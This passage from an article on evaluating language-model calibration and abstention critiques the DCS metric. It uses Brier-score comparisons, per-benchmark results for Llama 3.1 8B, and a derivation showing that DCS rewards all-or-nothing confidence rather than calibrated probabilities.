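| | A | B | C | D | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-hedging model | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abstention-hedging model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The next table shows both models' DCS, along with their Brier scores and normalised entropy under different treatments of "I don't know". A higher DCS is better, as is a lower Brier score.

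| Measure | Error-hedging | Abstention-hedging |
|---|---|---|
| DCS | −0.19 | 0.12 |
| Brier score over five options | 0.529 | 0.537 |
| Normalised entropy over five options | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Brier score after dropping "don't know" and rescaling | 0.528 | 0.186 |
| Normalised entropy after dropping "don't know" and rescaling | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Brier score after sharing "don't know" equally among A to D | 0.529 | 0.347 |

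Over five options, the Brier score and entropy barely distinguish the models, and the error-hedging model gets a slightly better Brier score. "I don't know" is never the correct option, so the Brier score counts it as a wrong answer. A model that put all its probability on it would score 2, the same as a model that put all its probability on any other wrong answer.

Dropping "I don't know" and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 reverses the ranking. The model that hedged with "I don't know" had put little probability on the wrong options, so its probability for C rises from 0.40 to 0.66. But rescaling ignores how often the model would decline to answer. A model with 99% on "I don't know" and 1% on the correct option would get a perfect Brier score of 0.

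Sharing the "don't know" probability equally among the four options avoids both problems. A model that puts all its probability on "don't know" then scores 0.75, the same as a model that gives the four options equal probabilities. This is reasonable, since it has expressed no preference among the answers. An evaluator who drops the "don't know" option instead can report its average probability alongside the score.

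Both models' most probable reply is C, so a user who saw only that reply would notice no difference between them. If the models sampled their replies instead, the error-hedging model would be wrong 59% of the time and the other model 21%.

### Twelve benchmarks and six models

Burns computed DCS for six models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. The prompts included a warning that mistakes "may be penalised", without specifying the penalty, and the option to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. On six of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. Burns reads this as evidence of systematic overconfidence and a strong tendency to hallucinate.

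The number of options explains part of the pattern. A model that gives equal probabilities to K options and "I don't know" has a DCS of

K(2 − K) / (K + 1)²

This is 0 for two options, −0.32 for four and −0.66 for ten. DialoGPT-Medium, a small chat model from 2020, came close to these values, with 0.00 on the two-option test PIQA, −0.34 on HellaSwag and −0.62 on MMLU-Pro. No model scored clearly below zero on any two-option benchmark. Of the six benchmarks on which every model scored below zero, five normally have four or more options, and the sixth, TruthfulQA, has a varying number.

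Burns also reports accuracy and a "ternary score", which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting the ternary score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The paper also includes accuracy weighted by confidence, which is the average probability of the correct option on the questions the model got right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

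| Benchmark | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Average probability when right | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.8% | 32.2% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.5% | 59.5% | 0% | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| HellaSwag | 69.0% | 28.4% | 2.6% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| SciQ | 88.3% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| ARC | 14.0% | 2.1% | 83.9% | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0.01 |

On HellaSwag, the model was right 69% of the time but gave those right answers an average probability of only 0.26, when an even split over the five replies would be 0.20. The score is negative because the probabilities were nearly flat, which is hard to call overconfidence, and DCS counts all the probability on wrong options against the model, regardless of how it is distributed among them. A model with 25% on each of four options gets −0.50, the same as a model with 25% on the correct option and 75% on one wrong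 option, although their Brier scores are 0.75 and 1.125 respectively.

Llama 3.1 8B was very cautious on ARC, ranking "I don't know" first on 84% of the questions and a wrong answer first on only 2%, but its DCS was still negative. Burns's scoring method probably contributed to the flat distributions. Except on the lettered tests, Burns scored full answer texts and corrected for their length, which tends to bring the options' probabilities closer together.

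How often Llama 3.1 8B abstained also depended heavily on the format. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the options were letters and the abstention option was a question mark, which the model never ranked first. On PIQA, the options were full texts and the abstention option was "I do not know", which the model always ranked first, so its accuracy was 0%. Burns attributes such accuracies to a failure to understand the instructions. Another possible cause is that the prompt contained the phrase "I do not know", which makes its words easy to predict.

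Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar sensitivity in generated replies. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, with a stated threshold of 0.75. The models abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". In that format, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have made the models more cautious.

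Moon also tested whether the models failed to use the threshold only because they did not know how likely they were to be right. Moon gave them that probability in the prompt and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). When a small model puts a high probability on "I don't know", it may therefore be responding more to the wording of the prompt than to the risk of being wrong.

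### The report that earns the best expected score

Suppose a model's best option has a probability q of being right. The model puts a share s of its probability on that option and the rest on "I don't know". With the default weights, its DCS is s² if the option is right and −s² if it is wrong, so its expected score is

q × s² − (1 − q) × s² = s²(2q − 1)

If q is above one half, this rises with s, so the best report is complete certainty. If q is below one half, the best report is complete abstention. The best report therefore switches from complete abstention at 49% to complete certainty at 51%. Other weights change the threshold, but the switch remains abrupt.

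As with the linear score, a model does best by putting all the probability it doesn't assign to "I don't know" on the most likely option. If its honest probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, reporting them gives an expected DCS of −0.16. Putting everything on the first option would give an expected 0.20, and abstaining would give 0. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a negative average, and training a model on DCS would push it towards total confidence in answers that are wrong up to half the time.

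The all-or-nothing switch comes from using a single threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an abstention score on a convenient scale, where a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. Suppose a model states a confidence c and answers at every threshold below c. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Adding up the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

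∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

and doubling this gives

2cy − c² = y − (c − y)²

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages an abstention reward over evenly spread thresholds. The result is correctness minus the chosen-answer Brier score, the same reward that Damani and colleagues used in training.

The table compares expected scores under DCS and under this average. For DCS, the confidence is the share s of probability on the best option, and the rest is on "I don't know".

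| Confidence | DCS, q = 0.7 | Average over thresholds, q = 0.7 | DCS, q = 0.4 | Average over thresholds, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.40 | −0.03 | **0.16** |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | **0.49** | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 | **0.40** | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Under the average, the best confidence is the true probability, 0.7 or 0.4. Under DCS, the best confidence is 1 when the true probability is 0.7 and 0 when it is 0.4.

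### Trustworthy behaviour or calibrated probabilities

Burns anticipates this objection and writes that DCS is "intentionally not a proper scoring rule". It is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, above all abstaining instead of being confidently wrong, rather than to elicit calibrated probabilities. Burns adds that test questions, unlike tomorrow's weather, have settled answers, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct.

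The point about settled answers is unconvincing, because the uncertainty is in what the model knows, and an evaluator can still check calibration over many questions. The point about behaviour is stronger, because many users never see a probability. If a help line gives each caller one reply, and its operator knows roughly how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, a score with a single threshold based on that difference suits the operator's problem. The ternary score with a suitable penalty meets this need more directly than DCS, because it is calculated from the replies that callers would receive.

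Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding doubtful answers also protects people who ignore warnings of low confidence. They note that good calibration alone does not prevent false answers, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Calibrated probabilities suit users whose thresholds differ or change, and people who must combine the model's answer with other evidence. A doctor may want to rule out a dangerous disease that has a 5% probability, but a model trained to abstain unless an answer's probability exceeds one half would never mention it. A program can apply any threshold to calibrated probabilities afterwards, but it can't recover the probabilities from an all-or-nothing report, which is the same at 55% as at 95%.

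Applying a threshold afterwards works only if the probabilities are calibrated for the questions at hand. Moon had models estimate whether their own answers were right, recalibrated those estimates on TriviaQA, and used a program to determine when to answer on PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. At a threshold of 0.75, this scored worse than telling the models to answer or say "I abstain". *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains the model to adjust its abstentions to a target stated in the prompt, so it needs no outside rule.
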